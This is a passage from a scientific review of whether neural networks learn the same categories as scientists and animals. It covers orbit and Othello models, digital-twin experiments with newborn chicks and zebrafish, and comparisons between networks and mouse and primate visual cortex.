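They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). A comparison model that was directly given the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

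Part of the failure may be due to missing information. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the planet's path hardly depends on its mass as long as the sun is far heavier. A network that receives only positions therefore has little evidence about the masses, which the comparison model was given. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because the positions do determine the distance from the sun, and three of the five formulas left that distance out.

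Networks trained on the board game Othello instead learned categories that suited their objective and were coarser than the real differences between boards. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on lists of moves, and the networks' top predicted next moves were legal about 90% of the time or more. But when one was then trained to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. On other new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same moves.

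### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits to the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with an unrelated representation for each one, so it had to learn which bins were adjacent, and it never learned this very well. Liu and colleagues instead entered positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

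Before Newton, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. An ellipse summarises the whole path, while Newton's law gives the force at each moment. Liu and colleagues fitted probes for both descriptions. The table shows the share of the variation that the probes explained.

| Positions available | Newton's forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

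The network with a memory of two positions represented forces almost perfectly, and the one with a memory of a hundred represented the ellipse. The second network also made better predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

Both descriptions are correct for these orbits, and both networks learned from the same simulated world with the same objective. The description a network favoured depended on how much of the past it could use. This fits the more moderate form of pluralism, since the learner's design selected one of two good descriptions. It is harder to reconcile with the view that every capable learner will settle on the same description, since the network that favoured Kepler's description predicted better.

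However, this evidence comes from probes. The description that a network supposedly didn't favour still scored about 0.9, presumably because forces and ellipses are both closely related to the same positions. A high score therefore means little here unless it is compared with the score for the other description. It would be useful to apply Vafa and colleagues' test to both networks. If the short-memory network uses forces, it should need fewer examples than the other network to learn to predict them in new solar systems.

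### Finding a category before scientists do

When Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table, he left gaps for undiscovered elements and predicted their properties. Chemists later discovered gallium, which fitted one of the gaps well. A network could provide similar evidence if it formed a category unknown to science and researchers then confirmed it by other means. Because the category was unknown, nobody could have put its label into the training data or fitted a probe to it. To rule out batch effects as well, researchers would have to confirm the category with a different instrument, using properties that the network's input did not include.

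The nearest case among these models is a feature that Brixi and colleagues found in Evo 2. It responds to known *prophages*, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. It also responds to several regions that a standard detection program had not marked as viral but that contain genes often found in prophages, such as ones for enzymes that insert DNA into a genome.

These could be prophages that the program had missed, but the genes are only suggestive, and the feature responds not only to viral DNA. Bacteria keep short pieces of DNA from past infections between repeated sequences in their genomes, and the feature responds to those pieces too. It still responded when the researchers replaced them with scrambled sequences. Brixi and colleagues reasonably infer that the network associates that part of the genome with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences.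 But the feature can therefore respond where there is no viral DNA.

Laboratory work could test whether the unmarked regions came from viruses, but a positive result would only add members to an existing biological category. A better candidate for a new category would be a feature that appeared in both Evo 2 and GenomeOcean but matched no known label. Biologists could delete the stretches of DNA that activated this feature from several species of bacteria. They could then check whether the deletions had similar effects, and whether deleting other stretches of the same length had those effects too.

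## Newborn animals and networks raised in the same environment

A category that an animal forms within days of birth could come from an inherited bias or from what the animal has seen. Researchers can test whether the bias is necessary by training a network on the same sights. Most newborns need a parent, which makes it hard to control what they see. Chicks can walk and feed themselves on the day they hatch, so researchers can raise each one alone in completely controlled surroundings.

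### The digital twin method

Most of this work comes from Justin Wood's group at Indiana University. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared chicks with networks by building a *digital twin*, a virtual copy of an animal's rearing environment in which researchers train and test an artificial learner. The method has six steps:

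1. Raise chicks in a controlled chamber and test which objects they recognise.
2. Copy the chamber in a video game engine and record what a simulated chick would see there during the rearing period.
3. Train a self-supervised network on those images, then freeze it.
4. Record what the simulated chick would see during the tests.
5. Train a simple classifier on the frozen network's representations of some of the test images, and check whether it can identify the objects in the others.
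6. Compare the network's performance with the chicks'.

The chick data came from an experiment Wood published in 2013. Thirty-five chicks hatched in darkness, and experimenters wearing night-vision goggles moved each one to its own white chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60° every six seconds. Chicks *imprint*, meaning they become attached to something they see early in life and try to stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed the chick's own object and the other an unfamiliar object, and a camera recorded which screen the chick stayed closer to. The chick's own object was shown from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new.

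The test in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* was hard because the unfamiliar object had the same size and colour as the chick's own and always appeared from the angles at which the chick had seen its own object during the first week. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was therefore closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen, so a chick that simply compared images would have chosen the wrong screen. However, 87% of the chicks recognised their object across the new views.

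To collect images for the networks, the simulated chick walked to random places in the virtual chamber, watching the object as it went, and turned its head in several directions whenever it stopped. Pandey and colleagues trained 18-layer convolutional networks on 10,000 of these images, using five self-supervised objectives. The classifier then trained on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the viewpoint ranges and had to tell the objects apart in the twelfth. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Actual accuracy ranged from 68.5% for a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them, to 82.6% for SimCLR, which learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture.

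### How much comes from the wiring

A network can score above 50% without learning anything. Pandey and colleagues also tested untrained convolutional networks with random weights, and the deeper ones did surprisingly well.

| Convolutional network | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
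| 34 layers, SimCLR | 76.1% | about 80% |

The untrained 34-layer network did better than the trained 18-layer variational autoencoder. Convolution builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern is the same wherever it appears, and each extra layer applies those assumptions again. The small networks had less of this built-in structure and gained much more from training. Built-in structure and learning can therefore substitute for each other, and an animal's score on the task doesn't show how much it relied on each.

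A room with only one object in it still offers a great many views. The best network, a 10-layer SimCLR network, stopped improving at around 20,000 images. Pandey and colleagues estimate very roughly that even 80,000 images correspond to about four hours of a newborn's life, counting sleep, whereas the chicks had a week.

### Learning from time

SimCLR's altered copies are artificial, since nothing in the chamber blurs or recolours the object for the chick. A more natural objective trains the network to give similar representations to images that occur within about 300 milliseconds of each other, and different ones to images further apart in time. Successive views of a rotating object occur close together, so this objective trains the network to represent them similarly.

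Chicks also seem to rely on how an object's appearance changes over time. Pandey and colleagues cite experiments in which chicks raised with an object that moved too fast or too jerkily failed to recognise it from new viewpoints.

The time-based objective worked for convolutional networks, including the four-layer one that had started near chance. It also worked for transformers, which have no convolution. Making an untrained transformer larger did not improve its performance. After training, the transformers did slightly worse than the convolutional networks but matched or exceeded the chicks, so the task does not require a convolutional design.

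The time-based networks also tended to score poorly on the same viewpoints as the chicks. Pandey and colleagues correlated each network's scores on the 12 viewpoint ranges with the chicks' average scores. All the time-based networks except the smallest transformer resembled the average chick at least as closely as individual chicks did. A match across viewpoints is better evidence of similar learning than a similar overall score. However, some views may be hard for any learner because they hide most of what distinguishes the two objects. Comparing these results with an untrained network's errors would show how much of the match comes from the pictures.

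### What the classifier adds

The classifier learned from labels and saw both objects from many angles, while the chicks had no labels and had seen one object from one range of angles. Pandey and colleagues reduced this advantage by training the classifier on a single range of angles. Its scores were lower but still better than guessing.

They then removed all labels and trained a decoder on each frozen network to reconstruct images from the rearing period. They assumed that a network that recognised its object would reconstruct new views of it better than views of the unfamiliar object. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers did so, but the reported statistics imply an average difference of at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. The networks evidently contain the information needed to recognise the object, but use it much less effectively without labels.

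Another experiment by Pandey and colleagues raises doubts about how much the shared environment matters. They trained the same kinds of network on video from cameras worn by adults in daily life, then gave them the chicks' test. Overall, these networks scored about the same as those raised in the virtual chamber, though some did better and some did worse. Pandey and colleagues rightly conclude that the chamber offers enough to learn from. But the networks trained on adults' video were not raised with either object, so the classifier test must measure general visual features more than knowledge of a particular object. Networks trained on noise also acquire many such features.

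Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they compared networks with only one animal study, and that chicks and networks may solve the task in different ways. Both might recognise a part of the object, or a flat pattern on it, instead of its three-dimensional shape.

### Machines that choose their own views

The simulated chick in that study followed a fixed program, while real chicks choose where to go and what to look at. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* describes an experiment with machines that also made these choices. The researchers put 312 networks into virtual bodies in copies of the same chamber and rewarded them for finding novel or unpredictable sights. All the chicks had imprinted, but only 37% of the machines did. 5% of the machines recognised their object across new views, and 21% preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what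 they had seen before.

The machines also differed from one another far more than the chicks did, although the machines all had the same design and were raised in the same chamber. Evidently the environment alone doesn't determine what a learner learns, and something in chicks leads them all to the same result.

The machines' low scores may partly reflect what they were trained to do. Chicks try to stay near familiar objects, whereas training rewarded these machines for novelty, so a machine could recognise its object and have no incentive to approach it. The machines' networks were also very small, with two convolutional layers for vision.

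In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) gave each machine a motive to approach the imprinted object by rewarding it according to how much of its view the object filled. Nearly all the machines learned to approach it. Each chick and each machine had grown up with one object rotating in front of one background picture, so the two had always appeared together. The study tested whether the machines could separate the object from its background by showing it on new backgrounds, and sometimes from new angles.

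The chicks recognised their object whatever was behind it, but none of the machines did. The machines had learned the object and background as a single thing, and when the background gave no clue, the basic machines did no better than guessing. Garimella and colleagues tried larger networks, networks with a memory, an artificial retina that responds to change, and ten times as much training. They also gave some machines vision networks already trained on huge collections of pictures, including one built to pick out objects. These machines failed too, even though parts of the pretrained networks did separate the object from the background. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the machines had the right features but didn't learn which ones to use.

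This is a clear case of inductive bias, because "the object" and "the object on that background" fit everything a chick has seen equally well, yet chicks prefer the first. Garimella and colleagues think that motion explains the preference, because objects move separately from what is behind them and young animals attend to what moves. If so, the data contained a clue for separating object from background, and the chicks were prepared to use it. The result covers only the algorithms they tried, with five machines for each algorithm and rearing condition, so it doesn't show that networks in general need an inherited bias to separate objects from backgrounds.

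### From colour to shape

The group later returned to networks that only watch. *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) tested whether a network would group objects it had never seen by shape or by colour, using 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours. Untrained transformers grouped the objects by colour. After training on 80,000 images from a virtual chamber with one rotating object, they grouped them by shape, as chicks do. They did not develop this preference for shape when the researchers restricted where the simulated chick could look or move.

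The networks may have learned the category of shape partly from the training procedure, and not only from moving around in the world. The standard procedure changed the colours of most images at random and turned some of them grey, which teaches a network that colour is unimportant. The researchers recognised this problem and replaced the alterations with a filter modelled on the rods and cones of the human retina. The networks still learned shape. The filter is a more realistic source for the bias, but the bias now comes from the sensor, and eyes are also products of evolution.

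*Common Visual Learning Constraints in Transformers and Newborn Brains* extends the comparison to line drawings and tests whether chicks and networks share failures as well as successes.

### Schools of artificial fish

Zebrafish can also grow up in controlled surroundings, and they begin to turn towards one another about a week after fertilisation. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, asked whether this requires an inherited rule for staying together. They put 20 artificial fish into a virtual tank and gave each one its own network, a camera on the front of its head, and a reward for curiosity. This reward was larger when the fish saw something its network had failed to predict, and the program contained no instructions about other fish.

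The artificial fish moved at random at first and later swam in groups. McGraw and colleagues suggest that in a plain white tank, other fish are the least predictable things to look at, so a curious fish learns to keep them in view. Four versions of the curiosity reward all led the fish to swim in groups.

An earlier study had described real zebrafish with a simple rule. If a fish has *N*₁ others on one side and *N*₂ on the other, the probability that it turns towards the first side is

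*p* × *N*₁/(*N*₁ + *N*₂) + (1 − *p*) × ½

where *p* is the share of its time that it spends interacting. The rest of the time, it turns either way at random. In real fish, *p* rose from 0.01 at 6 days to 0.47 at 24 days, and was 0.54 in adults. An adult with two fish on its left and one on its right should therefore turn left about 59% of the time. In the artificial fish, *p* also rose during training, to at least the adult level.

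The rule implies that a fish with companions on only one side is equally likely to turn towards them whether there are three or one. Real zebrafish behaved this way, but artificial fish turned more often towards three companions than towards one, which fits a rule that other researchers had proposed for sticklebacks.

Real zebrafish swam both side by side and one behind another, while the artificial fish mostly swam one behind another. McGraw and colleagues think this is probably because zebrafish have an eye on each side of the head and the artificial fish had one camera at the front. Both may have been keeping their companions in view, which a real fish can do by swimming beside them and an artificial fish by following them. If that is right, the same objective produced different arrangements because the sensors were in different places, as pluralists would expect. The researchers could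 test this by moving the camera or adding a second one.

In another experiment, the artificial fish grew up in groups of four, either all orange or all blue. Most later preferred fish of the colour they grew up with, while those raised alone showed little or no preference. Real zebrafish raised with companions of one pigmentation also prefer that kind, but they spend only about 62% of their time with it, while most of the artificial fish spent nearly all of theirs with the familiar colour. McGraw and colleagues point out that real fish also have to deal with hunger and other needs.

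These experiments show that schooling doesn't require an inherited rule, though zebrafish may still have one. The designers also helped the artificial fish to school by gradually stopping their learning during training, to imitate the *critical periods* after which parts of an animal's brain stop changing. Without this, a curious fish might eventually have learned to predict its companions and lost interest in them. Adding an unpredictable flickering light to the tank would be a good way to test whether real and artificial fish school for the same reason. If real fish ignored the light and artificial ones followed it, curiosity would be a poor explanation of why real fish school.

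### A world in which hidden objects jump

The virtual worlds in all these experiments obeyed ordinary rules. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a world that violated *object permanence*, the expectation that things continue to exist, and move along continuous paths, while out of sight.

They first raised eight chicks with a single virtual object and nothing that could hide it. The food was loose grain in transparent troughs, so that no chick would see one object pass behind another. In the tests, two screens rose from the floor of the virtual room and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more time near that screen during the first minute. In a harder version, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it off to one side, and seven of the eight chicks went to the right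 place.

The main experiment used eight more chicks, four in each of two worlds. In both worlds, an object repeatedly went behind one of two screens, and then the screens lowered to reveal it. The object was still behind the same screen in the natural world, but always behind the other one in the unnatural world. The two worlds were equally predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events over four days. In the tests the screens stayed up, so a chick that had learned the rule of the unnatural world should have waited by the screen the object had not gone behind.

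All eight chicks, including the four from the unnatural world, preferred the screen that the object had gone behind. The chicks completed about 1,660 test trials each on average, so there is little doubt about how these birds behaved. But four birds per world is a very small sample. It is enough to rule out that chicks in general readily learn the unnatural rule, but not enough to show that the unnatural world had no effect.

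It is also unclear how much the chicks understood. A chick that waits where it last saw its companion would pass this test without knowing that hidden things persist. The harder version in the first experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because the screen moved after the object had disappeared, but a chick could pass that version too by tracking the screen.

Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which experience did matter. Chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place had impaired object permanence. So object permanence can develop despite thousands of jumps that happen out of sight, but not properly if the chick sees objects jump.

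### Nativism and empiricism

*Nativists* hold that animals are born with knowledge of particular subjects, such as objects, space or number, while *empiricists* hold that they learn it through general methods that would work for any subject. Both sides accept that genes give a learner some biases but disagree about whether those biases have specific content, as Pandey, Wood and Wood observe in their work on shape.

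The most straightforward reading of the object permanence experiment favours nativism. Chicks that had never seen anything hidden expected hidden things to persist, and they still did after seeing contrary evidence. Wood and colleagues, who include the prominent nativist Elizabeth Spelke, call object permanence a core inductive bias. In 2013, Wood drew a similar conclusion about recognising objects from new angles, calling the machinery for it "an inherent feature of the newborn brain".

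Wood has since moved much closer to empiricism. According to the notes to a 2023 interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 173 Justin Wood*, he thought an approach that embraced both nature and nurture should replace the debate. In late 2024, Pandey and colleagues, including Wood, withdrew the 2013 conclusion because networks without innate knowledge of objects could learn the task from the same sights. They now credit the newborn brain only with a general ability to learn from changes over time.

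*Justin Wood* (Brain Networks Laboratory, 2024) recommends a talk from around the same time, *Radical Empiricism* (Indiana University), which has a bolder thesis. In the abstract, Wood argues that there is no need to postulate "mysterious core primitives" and that each brain develops through a kind of miniature evolution, in which experience selects among connections as nature selects among organisms. The abstract lists skills that networks have developed in digital twins, including shape-based vision, imprinting and social preferences. It does not list object permanence or the separation of objects from backgrounds, the two abilities for which the evidence from chicks is hardest for an empiricist to explain.

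The digital twins undermine the argument that newborns must have innate knowledge because they see too little to learn from. But a skill that a network can learn may still be innate in a chick.

### Learning before hatching

Wood and colleagues suggest a possible empiricist explanation for the hard cases. Before an animal first sees, its retina produces *retinal waves*, spontaneous bursts of activity that spread across it. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. A brain could learn from these waves to expect continuous motion. If a critical period then ended before the chick hatched, the expectation might become fixed too early for four days in an unnatural world to change it.

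Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested part of this idea in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*. They generated up to 160,000 images of retinal waves using a simulator with settings for chicks, based on recordings from real retinas. They then trained transformers on these images with the time-based objective, avoiding convolutional networks because those respond to edges even before training. The transformers' early layers became sensitive to the orientation of lines and their later layers to shape. Units in later layers also responded to larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have all these properties. In *Generic fitting models learn edge representations from prenatal retinal waves*, Pandey, Wood and colleagues (2026) found that sensitivity to orientation also emerged with waves simulated for other species.

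This is an advance for empiricism because it shows how an animal could be born with organised vision and still have learned it. But neither study tested object permanence, so the explanation of the chicks' behaviour in the unnatural world is still a conjecture. A digital twin could test it. Networks that learn to predict where the object will reappear should learn the unnatural rule as easily as the natural one. If networks that had first trained on retinal waves, and then largely stopped learning, instead kept predicting that the object would be behind the natural screen, the conjecture would be much more convincing.

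Retinal waves also make the two positions harder to separate. The waves are data, but they come from the animal's own retina, whose development its genes influence. Williams reports in *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision* that shortly before a mouse's eyes open, the waves start to flow consistently in one direction, which helps to set up the circuits for detecting motion. The mouse seems to be learning how the scene will move once it can see and walk. Because evolution has shaped the waves the brain learns from, the result is both learned, as an empiricist would say, and inherited, as a nativist would say.

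### Evolved biases and the ancestral world

If chicks inherit the expectation that hidden objects persist, their agreement with people about it reflects a bias in the learner, but that bias may also indirectly reflect the world. For as long as chickens have had ancestors with eyes, things that went behind a bush have generally stayed there or come out along a continuous path. An animal that expected otherwise would have lost track of its food and its mother.

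The unnatural chamber separates the world a chick lives in from the world its ancestors evolved in. The four chicks raised there were wrong about their own surroundings but right about the ancestral ones. Wood's comparison of learning with evolution is consistent with this result. If both fit a creature to its surroundings, an inherited bias is what a line of ancestors has learned, and an innate category can be as good a guide to the world as an acquired one.

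An inborn bias can also be a worse guide to the structure of the world if it mainly serves the animal's own needs. In imprinting, for example, a chick follows the first suitable thing it sees, which is normally its mother. The bias relies on a real regularity, but "thing to follow" is a category that matters only to young animals that need a parent. In the experiments, chicks imprinted on a picture on a screen. *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics* (Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues, 2026) reports that newly hatched chicks with no visual experience already prefer some visual patterns to others. The paper starts from the idea that perception should be tuned to features that are both informative and biologically significant. The world largely determines which features are informative, but their biological significance depends on the animal.

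To find out whether an inherited category is natural, we need learners with different ancestors and needs. If animals as different as chicks and octopuses inherited the expectation that hidden things persist, chicks' needs would be a poor explanation for it. If a network with no built-in bias towards this expectation also formed it from ordinary video, that would show that the world still contains the regularity to which the chicks' ancestors adapted.

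## What networks reveal about differences between mouse and primate vision

Mice and monkeys have evolved separately for tens of millions of years, and they see very differently. A mouse has no fovea, the small patch of the retina that gives us sharp central vision, and most of its receptors are rods, which work best in dim light. Researchers can't easily find out which categories a mouse forms for itself, but they can record its neurons and see which kinds of network best predict their activity. If different networks work best for mice and for monkeys, the way those networks differ may suggest why the animals see differently.

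### Scoring a network against neurons

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Show animals the same pictures many times and record how strongly each neuron responds.
2. Run those pictures through a network and take the activity of the units in one layer.
3. Compute an encoding score for each neuron, fitting the weights on half of the pictures and testing the predictions on the other half.
4. Repeat this for every layer and keep the best one.
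5. Predict the same neurons from those of other animals, and use that score as a ceiling.

Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, applied this procedure to recordings from mice that had seen 118 natural scenes 50 times each. Neurons don't respond identically every time, so even a perfect model would not score 1. The researchers corrected for this by dividing:

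corrected score = *r* / √(*R*_model × *R*_neuron)

where *r* is the raw correlation, and each *R* is the correlation between results from two separate halves of the trials. If *r* is 0.4, *R*_model is 1 and *R*_neuron is 0.64, the corrected score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

Their figures imply a ceiling of about 0.46, so other mice are not very good models of a mouse either, partly because 59 pictures is a small number for fitting the weights. The ceiling rose with the number of pictures, so a network that comes close to it now might fall further short in a larger experiment.

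### Why networks that name objects fitted mice poorly

The first successful network models of primate vision had learned to name objects. Their early layers best predicted responses in early visual areas, and their later layers best predicted responses in later areas. On *Brain-Score*, a set of tests that compares networks with primate neurons and behaviour, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet also tended to predict neurons' responses better.

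Mice did not fit this pattern. In *How well do deep neural networks … characterize the mouse visual system?*, Cadena, Sinz and colleagues (2019) used a network trained to name objects to predict the responses of thousands of neurons in four visual areas. The same network with random weights predicted them equally well, and the order of the network's layers did not match any order among the areas.

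Part of this result came from the choice of network. *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale* (Conwell, Mayo and colleagues, 2021) compared trained and random versions of 91 architectures. In 17 of the architectures, including the one Cadena and colleagues had used, the random version fitted single neurons at least as well as the trained one. In RSA, which compares whole patterns of similarity, the trained version always fitted better. Transformers gained much more from training than convolutional networks did, so the random networks probably did well because of convolution. But a network's accuracy on ImageNet made no significant difference to how well it fitted the mouse data.

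### Resolution, objective and depth

Nayebi and colleagues suspected that earlier networks were poor models of mouse vision because their input resolution was too high, their training objective was wrong and they had too many layers. A mouse can distinguish at most half a cycle per degree of its visual field, where a cycle is one light stripe and one dark stripe. Showing a cycle takes two pixels, so one pixel per degree is enough. The mouse's primary visual cortex covers 60 to 90 degrees, which suggests using images about 64 pixels wide instead of the usual 224.

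They tried several contrastive objectives in place of category labels. The most successful was instance recognition, which, like SimCLR, matches altered copies of the same photograph. They also tried the eight-layer AlexNet in place of the 16-layer VGG16. The table shows one sequence of changes from the old model to the best new one.

| Network | Width of pictures | Objective | Score | Share of ceiling |
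|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 224 pixels | Object labels | 0.260 | 56% |
| VGG16 | 64 pixels | Object labels | 0.332 | 72% |
| VGG16 | 64 pixels | Instance recognition | 0.378 | 82% |
| AlexNet | 64 pixels | Instance recognition | 0.413 | 89% |

Lower resolution accounts for almost half of the improvement in this sequence of changes, although Nayebi and colleagues present the training objective as their main finding. Reducing the resolution further eventually worsened the fit.

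Shallow networks are sufficient for predicting mouse neurons, but the evidence doesn't show that depth makes predictions worse. When trained on instance recognition, networks of 18 to 152 layers from another family all scored between 0.390 and 0.399, and a design with only four convolutional layers scored 0.401. AlexNet's advantage over VGG16 may therefore have little to do with its having fewer layers. In macaques, by contrast, networks with fewer than 18 layers predict neurons less well than networks with at least 50.

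A single four-layer design allows a fair comparison of objectives. It scored 0.328 before any training, 0.338 after training to judge depth, 0.360 after training to compress and reconstruct pictures, and 0.362 after training on object labels. The four contrastive methods scored higher, between 0.380 and 0.395, but the untrained network had already reached about 71% of the ceiling. In primates, contrastive and label-trained networks fit about equally well.

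Conwell and colleagues had found no such advantage for self-supervised networks in mice. The two studies used different recordings, which may explain much of the disagreement. Nayebi and colleagues relied mainly on electrodes, and on those data instance recognition raised the score of a 50-layer network from 0.377 to 0.395. It raised the score only from 0.307 to 0.311 on calcium imaging, which infers activity from fluorescence and was the source of Conwell and colleagues' data. Nayebi and colleagues have good reason to trust the electrodes more, because those recordings were more consistent between animals, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

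### What the mouse-like representation is good for

A contrastive objective has no obvious use to a mouse, so Nayebi and colleagues tested what else the resulting representation could be used for. They froze the first four layers of AlexNet and used them as the visual system of a simulated rodent that had to collect rewards in a maze. The rodent earned an average reward of 297 with layers trained contrastively on ImageNet, compared with 262 with layers trained on ImageNet's labels.

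They then reversed the test by training the visual layers in the maze. Layers trained on the maze's rewards did better in the maze than contrastive ones (462 compared with 412). But the contrastive layers transferred better to new tasks, such as recognising objects and textures and judging an object's position, size and pose. They also fitted mouse neurons better, whichever environment they had learned from.

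Nayebi and colleagues conclude that the mouse has a lightweight, general-purpose visual system, while primate vision is more specialised for categories. This is plausible, but one maze and a handful of picture tests cover little of what a mouse does. They also found that networks trained on ImageNet's photographs, which people took, fitted the mouse recordings better than networks trained on a rodent's view of the maze. This counts against the idea that a network should learn from an animal's own surroundings. However, the simulated maze may have been too plain, and the mice were looking at photographs when they were recorded, which would favour networks trained on photographs.

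### Two pathways from one objective

Mammals process what an object is and how it moves in partly separate ventral and dorsal pathways, respectively. The division is less clear in mice than in primates. Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021), in *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, asked whether a network needs two objectives to develop both pathways. They trained networks on video to predict the representation of what comes next, then used RSA to compare the networks with recordings from mice watching films.

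A network with a single pathway came to resemble the ventral areas, but matched the most dorsal area no better than an untrained network. Another version split after its first layer into two identical branches, each with half as many channels. After training on the same objective, one branch resembled the ventral areas and the other the dorsal areas. The ventral-like branch was better at naming objects, and the dorsal-like one was better at judging which way a cloud of dots was moving.

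Bakhtiari and colleagues explain the split by the demands of prediction. A network should ignore motion when representing an object's shape, and ignore shape when representing motion. These demands conflict in a single pathway, which seems to end up representing shape. But when the researchers trained the same two-branch network to label human actions, both branches became ventral-like. The split therefore depended on both architecture and objective together, and researchers who changed only one of them could have missed this.

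Scores also depend on the choice of stimuli. When Nayebi and colleagues used still photographs, which hardly test what a network has learned about motion, the predictive network scored only 0.363, below several networks trained on labels.

The 2025 Mouse vs. AI competition added behaviour to the comparison, with one track for foraging despite visual disturbances and another for predicting the activity of mouse neurons. Pham and Dao (2026), in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, describe how their team won both tracks with different networks. A network with two convolutional layers was best at foraging, while one with 16 was best at predicting neurons, so the network that performed more like a mouse was not the better model of the mouse's brain. The success of the 16-layer network is a further reason to doubt that mouse vision requires a shallow network.

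Other researchers train networks directly on neural recordings. They also call these networks digital twins, though they copy part of a brain rather than an animal's surroundings. Researchers can use such a network to predict neural activity without learning what eye or objective would have produced those neurons. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) therefore probes what these networks represent about the visual world.

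### Six hundred networks and four people

The largest comparison with human brains is by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*. They used scans of four people viewing thousands of photographs. They ran the photographs through 594 vision models, gave captions of them to 36 language models, and used a version of CKA to compare each model with 180 brain regions. A model's score was its average over the 5% of regions it matched best.

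Models that did better on standard tests also matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. The vision result differs from that in mice, where accuracy on ImageNet didn't predict the fit. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that a primate's visual system may have more in common with a network built to name things than a mouse's does. But people chose ImageNet's categories, so accuracy on ImageNet measures performance on a human task.

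Larger models tend to perform better, and wider networks can get higher CKA scores by chance. *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, a summary of the same study, reports that the correlations fell to 0.54 and 0.31 after Shen and colleagues controlled for model size. Ability still matters, but much less than it seemed from the original figures.

The shared photographs especially limit the result for language models. If someone in the scanner sees a giraffe and a language model receives the sentence "A giraffe stands on a path", the model may match the brain only because the captioner had already picked out the giraffe. The version of the study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also called *Alignment between Brains and AI*, therefore describes the language result as a match in the meaning of pictures, not a direct comparison between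 language and vision. The scans also don't show whether language models resemble people who are reading, or thinking about something they can't see.

Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. Vision models reached about 85% of their final match with the brain in the first fifth of training, while their accuracy rose more slowly. In ten tests of whether one measure helped forecast the other, past brain match helped forecast later performance in nine, and past performance helped forecast later brain match in three. The 2025 version suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary stepping stone to ability. The conference version calls them only an early correlate. The evidence supports only this weaker claim, because networks may just learn the most general features of pictures first.

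### Separating eyes, brains and ways of life

A mouse differs from a monkey in its eyes, brain size and way of life all at once. At one pixel per degree, a cat 30 centimetres long and 3 metres away is about six pixels long. A mouse might fail to distinguish the cat from a small dog because its eyesight is too coarse, because it has too little cortex, or because it should flee from both and so has no need to tell them apart.

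An experimenter could separate these explanations by training eight networks, one for each combination of high or low resolution, many or few layers, and a general or category-based objective, then scoring them all against neurons from both species. If lower resolution improved the fit to mice and worsened the fit to monkeys at every depth and with both objectives, the eyes would explain part of the difference. Existing results cover only some of these combinations, and the mouse and primate scores come from different pictures and recordings.

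Such an experiment could show which changes make a network more like a mouse, but not why mice evolved that way. In the simulations where eyes evolved along with their tasks, coarse vision evolved because detail wasn't useful. Mice may likewise have low-resolution vision partly because of how they live.

### Do flexible maps fit everything?

All these conclusions assume that a better score means a better model. One objection is that fitting separate weights for every neuron is so flexible that very different networks will all score well, as the nine architectures in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* did on human brain data. An untrained network also reached most of the ceiling score on the mouse data.

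For example, suppose an animal's neurons respond only to the shape of an object. Network A represents only shape, while network B also represents colour and the brightness of the background. A weighted sum of B's units can ignore colour and brightness, so both networks predict the neurons perfectly. In the other direction, the neurons predict A's units but not B's units for colour and brightness.

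Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) base their reply on this second direction in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They argue that we should compare a network with a brain exactly as we compare two brains, by mapping both ways and using the strictest kind of map that still predicts one animal from another as well as possible. That was a weighted sum for people, but for mice a slightly different map did better, one that first approximately undid how a neuron turns its input into a firing rate.

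Predicting human brain scans from several networks barely distinguished the networks, but predicting the networks from the scans separated them strongly. This second direction favoured networks trained to keep units with similar responses close together, as the cortex does. Stricter maps were not always better. Matching individual neurons one to one failed to identify the same brain area in two animals, so it also distinguished different areas poorly.

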